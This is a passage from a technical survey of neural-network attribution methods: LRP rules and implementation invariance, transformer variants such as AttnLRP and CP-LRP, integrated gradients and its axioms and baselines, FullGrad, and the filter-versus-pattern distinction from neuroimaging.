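Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a baseline for every neuron. This helps show what the rules assume, but a baseline for one neuron need not be neutral for the network. For example, at (0.5, 1), h₁ is zero but h₂ is active, and the small network outputs 2.

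In deeper networks, the derivation also requires each neuron's relevance to equal its activation times a positive constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor is nearly constant because it depends on any one activation only indirectly. They also recommend networks whose biases are zero or negative.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reject the derivation. They wanted to understand why several backward rules barely respond to changes in a network's later layers, as *When Explanations Lie* (2019) had found. A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, within which its slopes stay constant, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region.

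The roots can be chosen in two ways. If they stay fixed under small changes in the activations, the result is the gradient times the distance from the root, which is gradient times input when the root is zero. If the roots move with the activations, their movement adds terms that can take any value, so a theory that was meant to narrow down the choice of explanation can justify any of them.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the roots on 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons. Every rule they tested placed some roots outside the input's linear region. The network's weights were random, so the experiment cannot show how large the resulting errors are in practice, but it does refute the claim that the rules guarantee valid roots. Sixt and Landgraf expect the rules to do worse on deeper networks because those have more linear regions.

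Later derivations cover more rules but also leave the choice of rule open. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players and recovers the whole αβ family, which deep Taylor decomposition had not covered, but the user still has to set α and β. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) unites the basic, z⁺ and αβ rules under one principle, in a combined rule whose weights can differ between neurons.

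### One function, two networks

A network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers makes the consequences of choosing a rule easy to see. There are at least two ways to build it:

- Network A computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
- Network B computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At (3, 1) both networks output 3. In A, x₂ contributes 1 to the output and the ReLU neuron contributes 2, so the basic rule gives them relevances of 1 and 2. The neuron's sum was 3 − 1, so it passes 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The two amounts for x₂ cancel, so the scores are (3, 0). In B, the ReLU neuron is off and the whole output comes from x₁, so the scores are again (3, 0).

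The z⁺-rule leaves B's scores unchanged but changes A's. The neuron in A now passes its relevance of 2 to x₁ alone, and nothing cancels the 1 that x₂ received directly, so A's scores are (2, 1). Both networks give the same output for every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could reveal a difference in how much x₂ matters.

The z⁺-rule therefore lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. The basic rule has this property on ReLU networks if the biases receive their own share of the output, because it then equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a counterexample in which the inputs absorb the biases' share. It compares ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which are equal everywhere. At (3,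 1) both output 1, but LRP assigns the inputs (1.5, −0.5) in the first network and (2, −1) in the second. If the bias keeps its share, the inputs receive (3, −1) in both networks and the bias receives −1.

The z⁺-rule has the advantage of smoothness, but its scores still depend on how the network computes the maximum. Under the basic rule, the scores jump from one input to the other as x₁ and x₂ pass each other, although the maximum changes smoothly. Montavon and colleagues built the maximum in a third way, from halves of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and showed that the z⁺-rule's scores have no such jump in this network. At (3, 3) they are (1.5, 1.5), which is sensible for a tie. At the same point, the same rule gives (0, 3) in A and (3, 0) in B, where the scores are also smooth but the networks don't treat the two inputs alike.

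One could also accept the dependence on wiring. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* says that such rules treat a prediction as messages passing through the network, so the network's structure affects the attributions by design. Network A starts from x₂ and adds the excess, and (2, 1) reflects that. This defence fits poorly with Montavon and colleagues' stated aim of understanding the function rather than its inner workings. Canonization, a common partial remedy, rewrites a network in a standard form before LRP is applied, for instance by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it.

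### Products, normalisation and attention

Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it can draw on, and applies a softmax to the products to get attention weights. It then uses these weights to average those tokens' values. A transformer therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which an ordinary ReLU network does not.

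When a function multiplies its inputs, the gradient times input scores may not add up to the output. Take f = ab at (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. Each input gets credit for the whole output, and the scores add up to 12. The total is twice the output because doubling both inputs quadruples the product instead of doubling it.

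One way to make the scores add up to the output of 6 is to treat a as a constant in the backward pass, which gives b a score of 6 and a nothing. Another is to halve both slopes, to 1.5 and 1, which gives each factor a score of 3. Nothing about the function makes either method better than the other. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so someone interested in the effect of removing a factor would give each a score of 6. The resulting total of 12 is a mistake only if the scores have to add up to the output.

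Normalisation causes the opposite problem. A transformer's normalisation layers rescale a token's values by their own spread, so doubling all the values barely changes the layer's output. The function f = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) also stays the same when both inputs double. At (3, 1) it equals 0.75 and its slopes are 1/16 and −3/16. Multiplying each slope by its input gives scores of 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to zero. If the backward pass treats the denominator as a constant 4, x₁ receives the full 0.75.

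Many transformers also have gates, in which one signal scales another. This is a product too, so the backward pass can either hold the scaling signal fixed or halve the slopes for both signals.

Two sets of rules for transformers differ mainly in how they treat attention. CP-LRP, from 2022, holds the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed and sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half of the relevance to each factor of a product, so the queries and keys also receive some. AttnLRP's advocates object that CP-LRP ignores what determined the attention weights. If a word affects the output only by directing attention to another word, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance.

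AttnLRP then uses gradient times input to pass relevance back through the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this step does not conserve relevance. When all its inputs are zero, a softmax still outputs equal positive weights, which act like a bias.

These rules need no special backward algorithm. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the scores as

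R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f(x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and ∇̃ is the gradient with altered steps at the softmax, products and normalisation layers. One backward pass is enough for all the scores, and RelP, a method for scoring components inside a model, uses the same kind of altered gradient.

### How the transformer rules perform

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24 in any order. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ receives half of the relevance and x₁ and x₂ share the rest equally, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6).

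An experiment tested whether this matters beyond arithmetic, using two networks with a simplified attention layer that has no softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function of images of handwritten digits, but they multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. Both sets of scores had at most a negligible correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single feature is removed.

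You and colleagues then compared the two sets of rules on BERT, a language model from 2018, which they had trained to classify sentiment. On SST, a dataset of short texts, the average correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, a dataset of longer film reviews, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. Holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers, and You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax step.

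Their other test gives a less clear ranking. It deletes many words one after another, once starting from the least relevant and once from the most relevant, and measures the gap between the model's average outputs in the two runs. A wider gap means the scores better separate important words from unimportant ones.

| Scores | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
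| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |

AttnLRP did slightly better on the short texts and CP-LRP on the long ones. Both did about twice as well as leave-one-out on IMDB, so a low correlation with leave-one-out does not mean that scores are poor. Leave-one-out probably did worse there because long reviews are repetitive. If a review praises a film five times, deleting one compliment hardly changes the output, so leave-one-out gives all five a low score even though deleting all of them would have a large effect.

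Evidence from images also favours fixed attention. *Playing the Network Backward* applies a version of the αβ-rule to a vision transformer and measures how well the scores match the object's location. The result was 0.711 with the attention weights fixed and 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention block. The paper chose the configuration using this same measure, and the measure assumes that the model relies on the object and not on its surroundings. The paper's best version of the αβ-rule outperformed every other method tested, including rules designed for transformers.

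In other models, the choice between the two treatments of attention hardly matters. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It compares LRP with gradient times input, two other methods and random scores by masking genes in order of their scores, and adopts LRP as its main method based on the results. In a model called STATE, replacing AttnLRP with a rule that holds attention fixed left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the test. Both rules could still be wrong, so the evidence for the ranking comes from the masking test rather than from their agreement.

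## The view that gradients should be averaged along a path

Several rules in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan wanted contributions that depend only on the function. Their method, integrated gradients, computes ordinary gradients at a series of inputs between a baseline and the actual input, then averages them.

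### Saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the problem with a function of one input:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

F rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises F from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, where the input has already had its full effect. The score correctly describes F's sensitivity at x = 2, since small changes to x do nothing there, but it is wrong as a measure of how much x contributes relative to a baseline of 0.

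The same thing happens in large networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog about the same research, describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times input summed to only 0.000046 over all the pixels, and its map highlighted an irrelevant area below a bridge. When the researchers brightened the photograph from black, the score levelled off once the photograph reached about a fifth of its full brightness.

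Part of that flatness arises because the output being explained is a probability. The slope of a softmax probability p contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.000039 here, so the slope is close to zero whenever the classifier is nearly certain. Using the logit removes this factor, but logits can level off too. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a logit rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from a black image to the photograph, and more slowly after that.

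### The formula

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Write g(α) for the output at each point. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

where the slopes are those at the current point. The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

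F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The i-th term of the last sum is feature i's distance from the baseline times its average slope along the line. This term is the feature's integrated gradients score. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), which proves completeness.

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much F rose.

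A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

score_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

In the example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the sum is gradient times input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the two differ. This check detects numerical error but not a poor baseline.

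In a ReLU network without biases, averaging gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same result as gradient times input. Scaling the input does not switch any neuron on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the line. The small network from section 1 gets (6, −1) under both methods. Averaging matters in the saturation example because that function has biases.

The original proof of completeness assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 rather than 1. Their corrected proof requires that F's rate of change is bounded and that F is differentiable at almost every point along the path.

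The second requirement can fail in a ReLU network. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ has no gradient where the two are equal, and they are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3). If the software treats the slope of ReLU as 0 when its input is 0, network A from section 3 gets scores of (0, 3) and network B gets (3, 0), even though both compute the maximum. Ties along a whole path should be rare, but where they occur, the scores depend on how the network computes the function.

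### The axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms because they did not trust the available experiments. If deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers a score, the ranking may be good, or the network may simply never have seen images with holes in them. They could find no test that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from damage to the image. They proposed these requirements instead:

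- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- A feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
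- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

"Sensitivity" in this list is a technical condition, not the slope. The plain gradient violates it in the saturation example. Completeness guarantees it, because if only one feature changes, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

The argument for implementation invariance is that attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs, and how the network is built is not part of that task. A network with more weights than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and chance may determine which one training produces, so explanations should not depend on which one it is.

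Integrated gradients has this property because the gradient does. For the maximum at (3, 1), it gives (3, 0) in both networks A and B. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), it gives each factor 8 whatever the order of multiplication, whereas AttnLRP's scores changed with the order. It gives (1.5, −0.5) for both of the networks to which LRP gave (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1).

Implementation invariance also prevents the scores from showing how network A computes the maximum, because the scores cannot depend on the details of the network's implementation. The researchers acknowledge on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog that their scores do not describe the logic a network uses to combine features.

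Even so, the scores can help developers find a flaw in a network's design. In a model that predicts the activity of drug molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so it treated atoms identically if they were of the same type and had the same number of bonds of each type. This is better evidence than a convincing picture because the researchers could check the explanation against the architecture.

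### What the uniqueness claims establish

A path method can integrate the slopes along any path from a baseline to an input, not just the straight line. Completeness holds for every path, but the individual scores depend on which one is chosen. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area of the rest of the unit square. The straight line gives each feature a score of 1/2, while a path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

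*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes two claims in favour of the straight line, but neither holds as stated. The first, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule about irrelevant features. The second is that only the straight line also preserves symmetry.

Averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge. One such average is the Shapley value, the formula from game theory behind SHAP. It switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at zero until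 both have changed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan say that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) corrects the first claim by adding the axiom that no score may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the rule about irrelevant features are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

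Fanale (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. *GRALIS* fits SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients into one general form for linear, additive and continuous methods, so those properties alone do not single out integrated gradients.

Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim with a counterexample. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They admit their example is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification.

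Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that scores stay the same when a feature changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, unlike plain gradients (section 2), because a change of units multiplies the distance from the baseline by some factor and divides the slope by the same factor. Among single paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can set every baseline value to 0 and every input value to 1, and symmetry then forces the features to move together.

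Another of their characterizations assumes a rule for dividing credit for a product among its inputs. If f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the baseline is zero and both inputs equal 2, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, in proportion to its power, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The theorem proves that anyone who accepts the proportional rule and a continuity condition must use integrated gradients, but it does not prove that the rule is right.

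Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. Linearity and completeness also have a drawback, since a theorem in section 8 limits what a reader can predict using methods that have both. None of the uniqueness theorems specifies which baseline to use.

### Choosing a baseline

Sarpong and Commey separate failures caused by a method's design from those inherent in the attribution problem. Saturation is a fault of methods that use only the gradient at the input, because averaging gradients along a path can remove it. Dependence on a baseline is inherent in the problem, because measuring an input's contribution to a difference in output requires another output to compare with.

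The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2). A baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for their baselines.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. This is not enough for the product, where the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have an output of zero but divide the same total differently. Their second, stricter condition is that the baseline should contain no signal. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope might score zero for "elephant", but its features would still influence the attribution.

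"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black baseline for images. Every black pixel then scores zero, as it does with gradient times input, however much the network relies on it. A white baseline would give white pixels a score of zero, and a grey baseline would do the same to pixels of exactly that grey.

Expected gradients, a later variant, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, so no single colour automatically gets a score of zero. However, the method needs more computation, and it explains a different quantity: the difference between the output and its average over those baselines.

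Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. As a baseline, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan set every number in each word's embedding to zero, although no actual word has that embedding. They justify this by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values.

Using a baseline solves one problem from section 3, which is that a logit may contain an arbitrary constant. Integrated gradients splits among the input features the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so the constant cancels.

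Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave their choice unreported or present the result as independent of it. They are right about the mathematics, and their view requires the user to state a comparison. A doctor could reasonably compare a scan with a healthy one. Someone who only asks which pixels mattered has not yet specified a comparison, and a black baseline is chosen by convention, not derived from the network.

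### What happens along the path

The points between the baseline and the input can also cause trouble. Sarpong and Commey warn that a straight line from a zero baseline may begin far from anything in the training data, where nothing has constrained the network's slopes. In the fireboat example, the score rose almost entirely at brightness levels below a fifth of the original, so most of the attribution describes how the network responds to very dark images. Completeness still holds, but it guarantees only the total, not that these images are a fair test of how the network handles ordinary photographs.

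One alternative, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. This avoids the black baseline, but using a blurred image is still a choice about what "absent" means.

A different problem is that irrelevant pixels can accumulate scores on stretches of the path where the output is nearly flat. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) examined a photograph for which the output barely changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, while the gradients stayed large. Positive and negative contributions canceled in the total but remained in the scores of individual pixels. Because the gradients tended to point in similar directions at successive steps, each pixel's contributions added up instead of canceling, as they would have if the directions had been unrelated.

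Guided integrated gradients avoids steep regions by changing only some pixels at each step, typically the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes. The result is still a path integral, so completeness holds. However, the intermediate images mix pixels that have reached their final values with pixels that haven't, and can look even less natural than those on the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by forcing the path back to the straight line at fixed points, which can reintroduce some of the noise.

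Adapting the path to the model also loses linearity, because the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either network alone. Sarpong and Commey say that the method also loses symmetry, but this depends on how it handles ties. Interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes, so a rule that moves tied features together treats them alike.

Walker and colleagues keep the straight line and change the weights. Their method, integrated decision gradients, multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing along the path:

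score_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_i) · g′(α) dα

Stretches where the output is flat then contribute nothing. To spend less computation there, the method first measures the output along the path, then places more gradient samples where the output rises fastest. In one example, 50 samples placed this way produced as good a map as 600 evenly spaced samples. On ImageNet, the method outperformed integrated gradients, guided integrated gradients and two other variants across three models, in tests that insert or delete pixels in order of their scores.

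Those tests reward a good ranking, but the new scores generally don't add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′). They add up to the integral of g′(α)² instead. For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, the score is 2, although F rises by only 1. Doubling a network's output also quadruples the scores. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps the completeness and linearity of integrated gradients for outputs that never fall, but the function above never falls and is a counterexample.

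The output can stay flat even when the gradients reflect real effects. For f = x₁ − x₂, the output stays at zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because the two features offset each other. Integrated gradients correctly gives attributions of (1, −1), whereas integrated decision gradients gives (0, 0). Guided integrated gradients also gives (1, −1), since the choice of path doesn't affect the attributions for a linear function. Weighting gradients by the change in output therefore removes real opposing effects along with the noise.

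### Why no map can do both jobs

The conflict between sensitivity and contribution is not peculiar to integrated gradients, as the theorem from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that section 2 mentioned makes clear. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret prove it for piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks, which have a formula w·x + b in each region of the input space. It uses two definitions:

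- A map has weak dependence if it is the same at every point of a region and depends only on that region's w and b. The plain gradient, which equals w, has this property.
- A map is complete if some fixed rule can recover f(x) from the map and the input. With a baseline, the rule may also use the baseline and its map, and must recover f(x) − f(x′).

This version of completeness is much looser than requiring the scores to add up to the output, because it allows any rule for getting the output from the scores. Even so, no map has both properties in general.

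With D inputs, a region's formula has D + 1 numbers (D weights and one bias), but a map has only D. Under weak dependence, two different formulas must therefore share a map. Completeness then requires the rule to produce the same output for both formulas at every point of the region, because the map and the input are the same. Two different linear formulas cannot give the same output throughout a region, which proves that the properties conflict.

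Counting alone is not enough, because interleaving the digits of two numbers can store both in one. The argument also requires the map to vary continuously with the weights and bias, which rules out such encodings. This is a mild condition for scores that people are meant to read.

With a baseline, the proof applies the same reasoning to two regions. Satisfying the rule then requires the difference between their biases, which the maps generally do not contain. There is no conflict if the network has no biases, or if the input and baseline lie in the same region.

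Srinivas and Fleuret show what this means for integrated gradients with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The ReLU network x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1) has these two formulas. From a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
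| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The gradient is the same at all three points, but the ranking by integrated gradients reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at all of them. But a measure of contribution should reverse in this way, because two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x₂ has the larger slope.

Their own solution is to give scores to the biases as well as the inputs. For a ReLU network,

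f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where b lists all the biases and ∇_b f lists the output's slopes with respect to them. The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and the product of each bias with its slope. It has weak dependence and completeness together, which is possible because it contains more numbers than a map of the inputs.

It also handles saturation without a baseline. For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gradient is 0, the outer bias receives an attribution of 1, and the inner bias receives 0. These values correctly describe the function near x = 2, where F is constant at 1, but they do not attribute F's rise from 0 to 1 to x.

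The total for the biases is f(x) − ∇ₓf · x, which depends only on the function, but how it is divided among the neurons depends on the network's wiring. In the equivalent network x − ReLU(x − 1), the same 1 goes to the bias inside the ReLU.

To make a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret rescale the bias terms from the convolutional layers and add them to gradient times input. The resulting map, FullGrad, did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels from ImageNet photographs. But it is still a single map of the inputs, so the theorem applies to it. Taking absolute values also helped in that test but hurt in another, where the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because that task depended on the signs.

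Averaging gradients along a path describes the difference in output between two inputs rather than the function's behavior at one point. At (1.5, 1.5), integrated gradients correctly attributes more of the rise from the baseline to x₂, but someone who wants to raise the output further should change x₁.

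## The view that an explanation should show how information is processed and encoded

Sensitivities and contributions both relate a model's inputs to its output, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know what happens in between. Scores for the pixels of one photograph do not provide knowledge of the network's mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decisions when they can use such knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach a practical goal such as controlling it more precisely.

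Networks often solve problems in ways people would not expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by hide texture rather than shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A saliency map could reveal the reliance on fingers, since they lie outside the fish. It would help much less with the elephant because the hide and shape occupy largely the same pixels, so a map that highlights the animal fits either explanation.

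### Why attribution is necessary but hard to interpret

In Sharkey and colleagues' account, researchers reverse engineer a network by splitting it into components, proposing a role for each one, and testing the proposals. Attribution helps them propose roles because it estimates what makes a component respond. A simpler approach is to collect the inputs that activate a component most and look for what they share, but this finds only correlations. For example, a neuron that responds to photographs of boats may be responding to hulls or to water. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call attribution methods necessary for causal explanations.

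They add that these methods are often difficult to interpret, for several reasons:

- Many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation of the effect they are meant to measure, and it is sometimes a poor one.
- Some methods produce scores that depend on neither the model nor the process that generated its data, a problem that section 7 examines.
- An adversary can train a model or alter an input to produce any attribution map, although Sharkey and colleagues also cite researchers who consider such attacks very unlike ordinary use.
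- Methods that remove or replace parts of an input can push the model outside the range of its training data, where it may behave unusually.

This seems to conflict with *Toward Transparent AI*, which warned that gradient-based methods cannot directly provide causal explanations. Much of the conflict comes from the two surveys using the word "attribution" differently. Sharkey and colleagues use it for both gradients and experiments that remove or replace a component. *Toward Transparent AI* puts those experiments in a separate category and says they help establish causes. Both surveys therefore accept that interventions can give causal evidence and warn that gradients only approximate it.

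The saturation example from section 4 shows why the difference matters, since the input had a slope of 0 even though the whole output depended on it. Researchers can use gradients to choose which components to test, then test them with interventions. The results of interventions also need careful interpretation, because the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others the experimenter disturbs at the same time.

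### Networks that compute the same function

The argument about processing follows from the definition of a slope:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h, as h → 0

where eᵢ is a change of one unit in feature i alone. The formula contains inputs and outputs but no layers, weights or intermediate values. If two networks agree on every input near x, they have the same gradient at x, however differently they work. This is the implementation invariance that section 4 presented as a virtue. For someone who wants to know how a network is wired, it is a limitation.

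Giving up the property does not solve the problem. The z⁺-rule assigns different scores to the two networks in section 3 that compute a maximum, but nobody could work out from those scores how either network computes it.

A difference in wiring that never affects an output still matters when someone edits the network. At (3, 1), both maximum networks output 3, but deleting the hidden neuron lowers one network's output to 1 and leaves the other's unchanged. Mechanisms also matter for prediction, because nobody can test a large model on every input. Two models may agree on all the tests and differ elsewhere. Their gradients at the test inputs would not reveal this, but knowing their algorithms might.

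The argument requires the networks to agree throughout a region, not just on the inputs that occur in practice. The functions x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. Language models receive a limited set of tokens, so two models could give identical outputs for every text and still have different gradients with respect to the tokens' embeddings. That difference would reflect how the models respond to points between the embeddings of real tokens, but it would not identify the steps either model takes.

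*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how much a gradient map can change when researchers rewrite a network without changing its outputs. The paper expresses an image classifier f as g − h, the difference between two streams whose gradients have no negative entries. The two gradients still combine to give the original, ∇f = ∇g − ∇h, but separately they change less under small changes to the input and focus much better on the salient parts of an image. Adding the same function to both streams would leave f unchanged but alter both maps. The clearer maps therefore depend partly on how the researchers split the network, and they do not necessarily show how the original network works.

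### Filters and patterns

The argument about encoding comes from brain imaging. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and treat a large weight as a sign that a channel picks up the brain activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

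Suppose that one channel records a brain signal y mixed with the heartbeat n, and another records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = y + n
x₂ = n

The heartbeat n is independent of the brain signal y. The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the heartbeat and recovers y exactly. If y = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are (4, 3), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although x₂ contains no information about y.

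Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they specify how to combine the channels to extract the signal. A pattern instead specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear model with one output, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, f) / Var(f)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Since f = y in this example, the covariance of x₁ with f is Var(y), and that of x₂ with f is 0. Dividing by Var(y) gives the pattern (1, 0), so the signal appears only in the first channel.

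A channel without the signal can receive the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, the average of the first channel differs between two classes and the average of the second does not, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier raises it to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, because it uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

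Which answer is better depends on the purpose. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs an accurate filter, while the surgeon needs the pattern.

The pattern depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose x₁ is now a company's income and x₂ its costs, and the two are independent and have equal variance. The model x₁ − x₂ computes profit. Its gradient is still (1, −1), but its pattern is (0.5, −0.5), because costs carry information about profit. The same function has a different pattern in each example, so a method that uses only the function cannot recover the pattern.

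Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied this argument to deep networks. They point out that the unwanted part of the data largely determines the direction of the filter. If the second channel picked up the heartbeat twice as strongly, the weights would have to change to (1, −0.5), even though the brain signal would appear in the channels as before. In their words, the gradient "tells us how to extract the signal, not what the signal is".

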